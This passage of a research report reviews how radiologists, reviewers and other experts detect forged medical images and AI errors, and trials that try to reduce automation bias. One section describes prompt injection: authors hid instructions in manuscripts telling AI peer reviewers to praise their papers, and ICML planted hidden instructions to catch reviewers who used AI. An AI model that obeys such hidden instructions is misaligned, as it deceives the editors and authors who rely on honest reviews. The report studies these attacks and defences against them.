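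Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to pick out the altered places in 20 more scans. After the warning, added tumours deceived them 60% or 70% of the time (the paper's introduction and results section give different figures), down from about 99%. Removed tumours still deceived them 87% or 90% of the time. The radiologists identified only two of 30 removals, and they suspected a removal in five of 23 places where there had been none. These rates are rough because there were so few judgements, but they give no sign that the radiologists could tell where a tumour had been.

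An added tumour at least gives a radiologist something to examine. One of the three radiologists noticed a pattern that revealed several of the added tumours as fake. The same radiologist also examined ten genuine scans and ten that the researchers had forged by a cruder method, and recognised all the fakes but wrongly rejected three genuine scans. Radiologists can therefore learn a forger's habits, though a forger who finds this out has a reason to change them.

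### Altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues tested a diagnostic program and radiologists on altered mammograms. The program was only moderately accurate on unaltered images. Altering the images it had classified correctly changed its diagnosis in 69.1% of cases, including 42 of the 44 images with a cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with one added.

The researchers showed five breast-imaging radiologists 436 mammograms, half of them fake, and asked whether each was real, not whether it showed cancer. The radiologists then studied 100 genuine images beside their altered versions, with the differences displayed, before judging 440 new ones. The table counts the few "unsure" answers about real images as failures to accept them as genuine.

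| Radiologist's experience | Fakes caught before training | Fakes caught after training | Genuine images not accepted before training | Genuine images not accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 6% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 39% | 35% |

Zhou and colleagues consider the training promising, but only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly became better at telling fakes from genuine images. The one with 13 years caught more fakes mainly by becoming more suspicious of all images, and rejected half of the genuine ones. The least experienced caught far fewer fakes than before. Experience doesn't explain who did well, since the best of the five had seven years and the worst at catching fakes before training had 14.

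The radiologists saw each mammogram without the patient's notes or earlier images. In a clinic they would usually have both, and an earlier mammogram showing a lump could alert them that it had been edited out of the new one. These hit rates measure how well radiologists detect manipulation from the image alone.

### X-rays of patients who never existed

Anyone can now produce a plausible X-ray by describing it to a chatbot. Tordjman et al. (2026) showed 17 radiologists from six countries 154 X-rays, half of them made with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The radiologists first rated the images' quality and diagnosed them without knowing the purpose of the study. Seven of the 17 noticed that some images were artificial. The "41%" in many news reports is this share of radiologists, not the share of fakes detected.

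Once the radiologists knew that some of the X-rays were fake, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes the lead researcher as saying that one in five artificial images went undetected. Since half of the images were genuine, this implies the radiologists also called about 30% of the genuine ones fake.

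The radiologists' medical skill did little to protect them from fake images. According to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, their diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both artificial and genuine images, so they correctly identified diseases in images of patients who did not exist. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, adds that years of experience did not correlate with success at spotting the fakes. Specialists in bones and muscles did better than other radiologists, perhaps because many of the signs of fakery were in the bones, which looked too smooth and had unusually clean fractures.

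AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a larger study with similar results, in which Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams asked 182 radiologists to judge 20 artificial images and ten genuine ones. Experience and familiarity with AI made no difference to accuracy, but specialists in the relevant field were right slightly more often than others (80.7% compared with 76.9%).

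Images from newer generators seem harder to catch. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used recent models from OpenAI and Google to make 1,280 chest X-rays, and mixed them with 320 genuine ones. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for artificial images, caught 45.0% of them. They caught 56.1% of those made from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those made when a model also had a real person's X-ray to work from.

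Two other studies report comparable rates. *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025) tracked radiologists' gaze as they judged X-rays, and *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* asked two neuroradiologists to judge MRI scans made by a specialised program.

| What the radiologists judged | Fakes caught | Genuine images called fake |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays from GPT-4o (17 radiologists) | about 80% | about 30% |
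| Several kinds of scan (182 radiologists) | 75% | 17% |
| X-rays in the gaze-tracking study | 74% | 14% |
| Chest X-rays from newer models (4 radiologists) | 45% | 8% |
| Artificial MRI scans (2 radiologists) | 19% | 17% |

Wang's radiologists were much less willing to call any image fake, as the last column shows. This reluctance, rather than better fakes, may explain much of the fall from 80% to 45%. The two groups were almost equally able to tell fake images from real ones, with a d′ of about 1.4 and 1.3, though the comparison is loose because the images and readers differed.

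By contrast, the radiologists could barely tell the artificial MRI scans from real ones. Four expert readers of bone scans did no better in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, where their average accuracy was 47.7%, about the same as guessing. The researchers in both studies made the images for medical research, not to deceive anyone.

Asking several radiologists can greatly improve the detection of fakes or make it worse. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, accuracy rose to 96.7% when the radiologists voted. But a vote helps only if most readers catch most fakes. If three radiologists each catch 34% and err independently, a majority vote catches only about 27%. A hospital could instead treat an image as suspect if any of the three flags it. This would catch about 71% of the fakes, but at Wang's false-alarm rate it would also flag about 21% of genuine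 images.

### What software can detect

A detection program should do better than a specialist at spotting fakes that deceive people but leave traces a machine can read. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained such a program and compared it with three specialists. The program correctly classified 89.8% of scans and X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologist. The gap was wider for tissue samples, where the program scored 95.8% and the pathologist 74.1%, and for images from inside the bowel, where the program scored 92.0% and the gastroenterologist 68.5%.

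Only one person represented each specialty, so the human scores could easily have been different with other participants. Li and colleagues had also trained the program on other images from the same generators, an advantage that a hospital couldn't count on. The program still scored 86.6% on eye images from a generator that wasn't in its training data. *HexMIL* (2026), which proposes a different detector for altered CT scans, says that existing programs still have trouble with unfamiliar generators.

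General-purpose models vary even more. On the same X-rays that Tordjman's radiologists judged, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time and GPT-5 83%, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, little better than guessing. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had generated the fake images. Hall reports that its accuracy fell to 75.5% on chest X-rays from another generator, still slightly above the radiologists' 70%. A forger may therefore deceive both the radiologist and the hospital's detection software by using a generator that the software wasn't trained on.

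In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Matthew Groh and colleagues tested how people respond to a detector's predictions, using videos and more than 15,000 online participants. Ordinary viewers and the leading detection program were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. In theory, a second opinion is most useful in this situation, and people who saw the program's prediction became more accurate than either people or the program alone.

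But when the program was wrong, its prediction often made people less accurate. Incorrect suggestions had the same effect on radiologists reading mammograms. Groh and colleagues also found that disrupting normal face perception, for instance by turning the video upside down, made viewers less accurate but mostly did not affect the program. The viewers apparently relied on an ability to read faces that nearly everyone has. No one has a comparable lifetime of practice with CT scans, so the result may not apply to medical images.

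### What a warning changes

Experts who don't expect forgeries seldom notice them. Mirsky's three radiologists remarked on one oddity in 60 altered scans, and ten of Tordjman's 17 radiologists never realised that half of their X-rays were artificial. Ignorance may be part of the reason, since Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, reports that 76% of Tordjman's radiologists didn't know that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays. Mirsky and colleagues also suggest that people absorbed in one task, such as looking for tumours, can overlook something obvious but unrelated.

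Tordjman's figures of 41% before the warning and 75% after it don't show how much the warning improved detection, because the first counts people who noticed at least something wrong and the second counts correct judgements about individual images. Mirsky and colleagues used a more comparable measure before and after their warning, and found a clear improvement for added tumours and almost none for removed ones. But the same three people did the unwarned trial first, so practice could have contributed to the improvement.

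Warnings also make people suspicious of genuine evidence. In one of Zhou's sessions, the five radiologists judged 100 genuine mammograms without knowing whether any were fake, and failed to accept between 8% and 47% of them. Zhou and colleagues argue that clinics could tolerate some false alarms to catch more attacks, but whether they could depends on how common the attacks are.

If one chest X-ray in 1,000 were artificial and radiologists performed as they did in Wang's study, then among 100,000 X-rays they would catch 45 of the 100 fakes and wrongly suspect about 7,600 genuine images. They would investigate nearly 170 genuine images for every fake they caught, and would soon have good reason to distrust their own suspicions. A warning is much more useful if it narrows the search, for example to the scans that passed through a compromised computer on one weekend.

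The warned radiologists in these experiments had just learned about the fakes, and in most of the studies their only task was to look for them. A hospital radiologist might instead have read a memo about forged scans six months ago and now have 40 patients' images to report before lunch. Her performance probably falls between that of the unwarned and warned groups, though no one has measured where.

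### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

Peer review offers a better view of what happens outside the laboratory. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in manuscripts they posted online. Someone reading the page normally wouldn't see the instructions, but a language model processing the file would receive them as input. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, all on one preprint site popular with computer scientists. Ten simply told the model to write a positive review. Three gave it a detailed outline of strengths to praise and minor weaknesses it could mention.

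The same searches of four other preprint sites found nothing. Lin regards 18 as a minimum, because authors could hide an instruction in the version they send to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. The searches would also miss any wording that Lin did not think to look for.

Some research suggests that hidden instructions can influence AI reviewers. Lin cites a study in which inserted text raised an AI reviewer's average score from 5.34 to 7.99. But when Lin asked a model for negative or critical comments, hidden instructions made no difference, so the effect may depend on what the human reviewer asks for.

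A reviewer who has read the paper should be able to defeat this manipulation easily, because it deceives only the machine and the reviewer can see that an enthusiastic review doesn't fit a weak paper. It works on reviewers who use a language model to avoid reading the paper. Like the lawyers who filed invented cases, they have nothing of their own to compare with the model's answer. Lin cites estimates that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT appeared, and that such reviews were more common close to the deadline.

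After the discovery, one author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a trap wouldn't need to benefit the author. It could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) drew the same distinction in a 2025 statement, quoted by Willison (2025). ICML accepted hidden instructions meant to detect forbidden AI use, but called it misconduct to hide an instruction in order to get a favourable review, even though it had banned its reviewers from using language models. It compared the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one.

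In 2026 the ICML organisers themselves hid instructions in all submitted papers to detect reviews written with language models. A model that followed the instructions would leave a telltale mark in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026) reports that this caught 506 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to. Of these, 51 had used them for more than half of their reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers it caught, who had to review in return for submitting their own work.

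The 506 reviewers apparently didn't notice that a hidden instruction had shaped the text they submitted. This is some of the best evidence of how experts at work respond to such instructions, but it doesn't show how many would have passed on undeserved praise, because an unobtrusive mark is easier to miss than a glowing review of a bad paper. ICML also says that it is not judging the quality of the reviews. A person checked every flagged case, which should have kept false accusations rare. Nobody knows how many reviewers noticed the mark and deleted it, or used a model that ignored the instruction, so these figures can't show what share of reviewers caught it.

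Some reviewers do spot hidden text. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, set a similar trap. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes how one researcher, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing, and then in the organisers' copy of her own paper. The organisers have been telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the papers. A reviewer who found it in only one paper could easily have concluded that its authors were cheating, because finding a manipulation doesn't show who is responsible for it.

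Journals and conferences have different rules on AI in peer review. Lin reports that 46% of the top 100 medical journals explicitly banned it, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has given every paper submitted to its 2026 conference an AI review in addition to the human ones. An instruction hidden in a paper would therefore always reach a language model, but human reviewers would still write their own reviews. The AI review also gives no score, so an author has less to inflate.

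Lin also suggests automatically comparing the text in a file with the text a person would see on the page. A mismatch would reveal most hidden instructions before reviewers received the paper. This is a rare case where a simple check can catch the known trick and leave experts free to judge the work, at least until authors find instructions that pass it.

### Job applications and insurance claims

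Job applicants hid text in their résumés to influence automated screening before researchers tried the same trick. Lin mentions these applicants but doesn't estimate how many there were or how often it worked. Success rates for AI reviews of papers can't be applied to résumés, because an employer's system may extract a few facts from a résumé instead of using a language model to evaluate it.

A recruiter can catch some of the resulting errors more easily than others. If hidden text lifts a weak applicant to the top of the list, she will probably read his résumé and may wonder why he ranked so high. But if she reads only the top 20 and an honest candidate has fallen to 21st as a result, she never sees that candidate's résumé. She could find such errors only by reading some of the rejected applications too.

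Applicants can also exaggerate openly, by repeating the words in the job advertisement or claiming skills they don't have. Theories of strategic classification describe this ordinary kind of gaming, which can deceive the recruiter as well as the system. An interview or a work test may then expose the exaggeration.

There are plausible warnings about altered photographs in insurance claims, but little sound evidence about how well claims staff detect them. Mirsky and colleagues describe how a claimant might profit from a false injury on a scan, and Tordjman and colleagues mention insurance claims among the possible misuses of artificial X-rays. Neither study tested an insurer. The figures for radiologists are a poor substitute, since someone assessing a damaged car can often inspect it, ask the garage for its records or compare the photograph with an earlier one. An assessor who has only the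 photograph may be no better placed than the radiologists.

### Experts at work against a motivated forger

In the studies of medical images, radiologists judged forgeries that researchers had made, usually in quantities no hospital would encounter. The studies don't show how radiologists respond when a claimant, criminal or colleague alters one chosen scan and has a reason to make the forgery succeed. Such a person could submit only the most convincing of several attempts, and radiologists would then catch a smaller share of forgeries than the studies' average detection rate suggests. But a real forger might lack the researchers' skill, and would have to make the false image agree with the patient's history.

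Records of exposed frauds can't settle the matter because, like the database of invented citations, they leave out the cases nobody caught. A hospital could learn more by secretly adding a few altered scans of invented patients to radiologists' normal work, with someone ready to step in before a report led to any treatment. Mirsky and colleagues used a covert device to intercept and alter scans on a working hospital's network, which showed that an attacker could reach the images, but radiologists judged their forgeries in a separate experiment. A test combining the two would also have to record how often staff challenged genuine scans, and whether they consulted earlier images or contacted the patient's doctor when something looked wrong.

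## Tests of ways to help experts catch errors

An institution that wants its experts to catch more errors can change when they see the system's output, what they see with it, how it trains them, or what happens to them when they get a case wrong. Any of these changes might raise the share of errors caught simply because experts reject more outputs overall, so a useful trial also records how many correct outputs they reject and how long they take. Many trials report only an overall score, which depends on how many errors the researchers planted.

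### Judging before seeing the output

A radiologist who must record a diagnosis before seeing the software's has to look at the scan first and can then compare the two. This requirement is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

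In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of delaying AI advice. They recruited 199 people online, showed them photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

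| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, though people without AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing designs therefore also led people to reject some good advice. Participants found these designs more complex to use. The experiment detected no difference among the three designs, so it can't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

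*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar response among professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the software's answers alongside the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The researchers treated the majority view of an earlier panel of radiologists as correct.

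On the findings where radiologists seldom disagree, those who judged first rejected 66% of the software's wrong answers, compared with 62% for the others. They also rejected 6% of its correct answers, compared with 4%. Both groups therefore had a sensitivity, d′, of about 2, so judging first seems to have made the radiologists more willing to disagree with the software but no better at telling when it was wrong. At these rates, judging first would reduce the total number of mistakes only if the software were wrong more than about a third of the time, and across all findings it was wrong about 6% of the time.

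The differences are small and the groups were tiny, so that threshold is very rough. The hit rates also overstate how well the radiologists caught errors. Every answer was set to "no" until a radiologist changed it, and most of the software's errors were false reports of a finding, so a radiologist could reject those by leaving the answer unchanged.

Judging first took no extra time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who judged first changed only 5% of their answers that conflicted with the software's, and they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the software.

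People can change their first diagnosis after seeing an AI's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI's diagnosis. They accepted it in 79% of the cases where it differed from theirs. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. Every clinician judged first, so these figures show the effect of the AI's advice but not whether the order mattered. Judging first also doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants who had already interpreted an X-ray became 4.8 percentage points less accurate after wrong feedback, and students became 9.6 points less accurate.

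Whether the expert or a language model goes first can also affect the model's output. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, a difference within the margin of error. Each case took 10 to 12 minutes either way. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The model alone scored nearly 90%, so its influence was usually good.

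The doctors who judged each case before consulting the model then pasted their answers into it along with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received them. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A hospital can avoid the problem by withholding the doctor's answer from the model until it has given its own.

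### Confidence ratings

A confidence rating is supposed to direct the reviewer to the outputs most likely to be wrong. This fails when the system gives a wrong output a high rating, as it may if someone has added a realistic tumour to a scan.

In one version of the meal experiment, the AI displayed its confidence level whenever that level was low. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who saw the confidence level did no better than those who saw only the suggestion and explanation.

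The veterinary radiologists saw a percentage for every finding, and a red triangle if it was 60% or more. Those who saw the output together with the X-ray reported 20% of findings rated just below 60% and 48% of those rated just above it. The software had rated the two sets of findings almost equally likely, so the radiologists were probably responding to the triangle. Among those who judged the X-ray before seeing the output, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

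A trial that took its ratings from other systems had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Some doctors also received a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations.

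The 7.6 points cover all six cases together, so some doctors may have rejected good advice while catching more of the bad. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the reminder. Errors that researchers insert may be easy for other models to spot. A mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from a misleading case description or a common gap in training data, and the other three models could then make the same mistake and turn the light green.

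### Explanations

Images showing what had influenced a biased model did little to help the hospital clinicians described earlier, although an explanation should help an expert find the faulty step in a system's reasoning. Language models can give reasons in words, which may be easier to check than images.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest received one of three outputs from GPT-4: only a diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis.

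Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. But asking for the reasoning also changed the model's answers, which were right in 80% of cases with reasoning and 75% with only a diagnosis, so radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where every form of the advice was right or every form was wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although a separate analysis that allowed for the model's correctness still favoured it.

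There is little sign that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch wrong diagnoses. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31% of the time without it. With the ranked list, they followed the top diagnosis 80% of the time. Length can't fully explain the difference, since the lists and the step-by-step explanations were both about 200 words long. Perhaps a list of alternatives makes radiologists think the model has already considered and dismissed them. These percentages come from only a handful of cases, which differed between formats.

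An explanation can also remove an expert's advantage. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how tutors and members of the public responded to AI suggestions about teaching, some of which were wrong. When participants saw only the AI's answer, tutors answered incorrectly on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 76% for the public. When participants also saw written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

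### Training on the system's failures

People with general training about AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

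Doctors who received sound recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. If the errors reduced accuracy only in those three cases, they reduced it there by about 29 points. Every doctor had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Letting people experience the system's failures may work better than telling them about failures in general. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, and this group later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice. Even so, some of the 24 participants followed a false diagnosis. Checking more also takes time, and it may catch few errors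 if the system seldom fails.

Such training can also make people suspicious of everything, as happened to one of the radiologists who studied altered mammograms. It also protects less against new faults and tricks than against recurring errors.

### Accountability and pay

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with students in a flight simulator like the one described at the start. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Holding students accountable for other things, such as how fast they responded, did not reduce these errors.

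The result is less certain for professionals. In a similar experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tried to make airline pilots feel accountable, with no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots might do that anyway.

At work, people are often held accountable for only one kind of mistake. A judge facing re-election may worry mainly about a release that goes wrong, and a senior IT worker may worry mainly about a damaged server. This pressure changes which error people prefer to risk.

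If an office pays a reviewer only for the errors she catches, say £10 each, it creates the same problem, because she earns the most by rejecting everything. If it also deducts £10 for each correct output she rejects, she earns the most by rejecting only outputs that are more likely to be wrong than right. An office more worried about missed errors than about wrongly rejected outputs could deduct less.

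Several experiments in this report paid people for accuracy, but each offered everyone the same incentive, so they can't show what effect it had. To calculate accuracy bonuses, an office would also have to know which outputs were wrong.

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

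Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

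Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) suggest that most of the effect comes from response bias. People who seldom see a target need stronger evidence before they report one, so they raise fewer false alarms. This is often sensible, but it is dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Urging people to be careful did little, but a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback did help. After the practice, people kept reporting targets more readily even when targets became rare again.

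Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they spot it, and a message explains that the threat was fictional. They also get a message if they miss it. The practice is meant to keep screeners looking, and it lets managers measure how often they spot the fictional threats. Its effect on finding real bombs is much harder to establish because there are so few.

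A hospital or patent office could insert wrong outputs into a reviewer's work in the same way, either to measure how well she normally performs or to keep her alert, but the two purposes require different numbers of test cases. The mammography study included too few cancers to change how common the disease seemed, so it measured how radiologists normally perform. To make a reviewer more alert, an office would have to insert enough errors that she came to expect more of them, and the share she caught would then overstate how well she did before.

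More alertness also brings more false alarms. The cautious reviewer described earlier catches about a third of wrong outputs and rejects 1% of correct ones. Frequent test cases might lead her to catch 60% and reject 5%, without making her any better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. If 1% of real outputs are wrong, she would then catch about three more errors in every 1,000 outputs and reject about 40 more correct ones. This is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. An airport would accept this, since a false alarm usually means a few minutes' delay and a bag search. A child-protection agency might not, if each false alarm sends an investigator to a family.

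Baggage screeners also have the evidence in front of them, because the X-ray shows the gun. But a wrong risk score may look normal until the reviewer opens the family's records, so test cases would help only if they got her to open them. The test cases would also have to resemble the errors the system makes. If an office inserted only citations to invented cases, it would train lawyers to confirm that cases exist, but it would not learn whether they notice when the model misdescribes a real case.

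The airport software reveals each fictional threat before anyone acts on it. An office would need the same safeguard, perhaps by using invented files or closed cases and stopping the test as soon as the reviewer decides. It would also need to collect many results before comparing individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 test errors has a hit rate of 60%, but the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way.

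### Time, information, authority and feedback

All these measures depend on working conditions, such as how much time people have, and researchers have tested those conditions much less. The study of patent examiners' hours didn't concern the review of algorithmic output. The trials in this section compared ways of presenting advice but didn't vary how long the experts had. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, which many clinics could not offer.

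Access to information outside the system probably matters a great deal, though the evidence comes mainly from comparing different studies. The hotline workers had a family's records, while the students in Zurich had only a pupil's profile, but the two groups also differed in many other ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an output that is harder to check. A direct test would give the same records to a randomly chosen group of reviewers and withhold them from the others.

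In tests, the authority to override an algorithm helped the lenders, who may have had information about the borrowers that the model lacked, but it didn't help the students in Zurich.

The evidence on whether people need to be able to override an algorithm without penalty is indirect. Allegheny County's approval rule may have discouraged workers from rejecting mistaken flags. The college admissions officers studied by Lee and colleagues had full discretion and were barely influenced by the scores, but no comparable group had to justify departing from them. An agency could test the effect of an approval rule by dropping it in some randomly chosen offices.

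The evidence that feedback on past overrides helps comes from the laboratory experiments on predicting reoffending, so it remains a reasonable guess that it would help judges or hotline workers. The feedback would also have to include overrides that turned out well, or staff might conclude that it is safest never to disagree with the algorithm.

Any of these changes could wear off as people get used to them. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that would reveal this. Some staff would always have the system, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at randomly chosen times. Comparing long-standing users with new ones would show the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost the system with those who never had it would show whether using it had weakened their own judgement, which experts need if they must decide before seeing the output.

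## Expert alone, system alone, or both: the comparisons

Most trials of algorithmic assistance compare experts who have the system with experts who don't. If the assisted experts do better, the trial shows that the system helped them, but not that they did better than the system would have alone. In the GPT-4 trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, the model alone scored higher than the doctors who used it. The patent search experiment didn't test Sigma alone, so it can't show whether an office needs the experts, despite its claim that expertise complements machine learning.

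Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about risk scores in court: how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and what happens when judges receive it as advice. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. A score may predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions if they ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. An institution deciding whether to replace experts with a system or give them its advice therefore needs results for the expert alone, the system alone and the two together.

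### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, systems alone, and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. On average, people with a system did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the system alone (g = −0.23, with a margin of error from −0.39 to −0.07).

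The average combines two opposite effects. The combination beat both people and the system when people were more accurate than the system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection produced both results with the same interface and the same system accuracy.

| Task | People alone | System alone | People with the system |
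|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The system was wrong 27% of the time on both tasks, so people had equally many errors to correct. They corrected far more errors than they introduced with the birds, but introduced more than they corrected with the hotel reviews, where they did little better than guessing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

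The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly biased against the combination, because researchers identify the winner from the same results, and some winners scored higher partly by chance. The experiments also tested a narrow range of arrangements. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and the system in advance. In those three, the combination outperformed the better of the two on average, but there was too little data to rule out chance.

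Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is more negative than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. The newer results do not continue the trend that had given some reason to expect improvement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

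Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so an employer can't use the rest to judge whether the person adds anything.

In two new findings about design, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, and AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. Explanations had made no clear difference in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

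### Why radiologists gained so little from a good system

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how professionals use advice that is usually better than their own judgement. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. For each possible finding, such as a cloudy area in the lung, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether to treat it or follow it up.

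The researchers varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI worked from the image alone, so the history gave the radiologist information the AI lacked. Most of the findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

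By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average and slowed them down by about 4%. The clinical history, however, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the standard.

The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. Their answers improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when it was uncertain. These effects roughly cancelled out.

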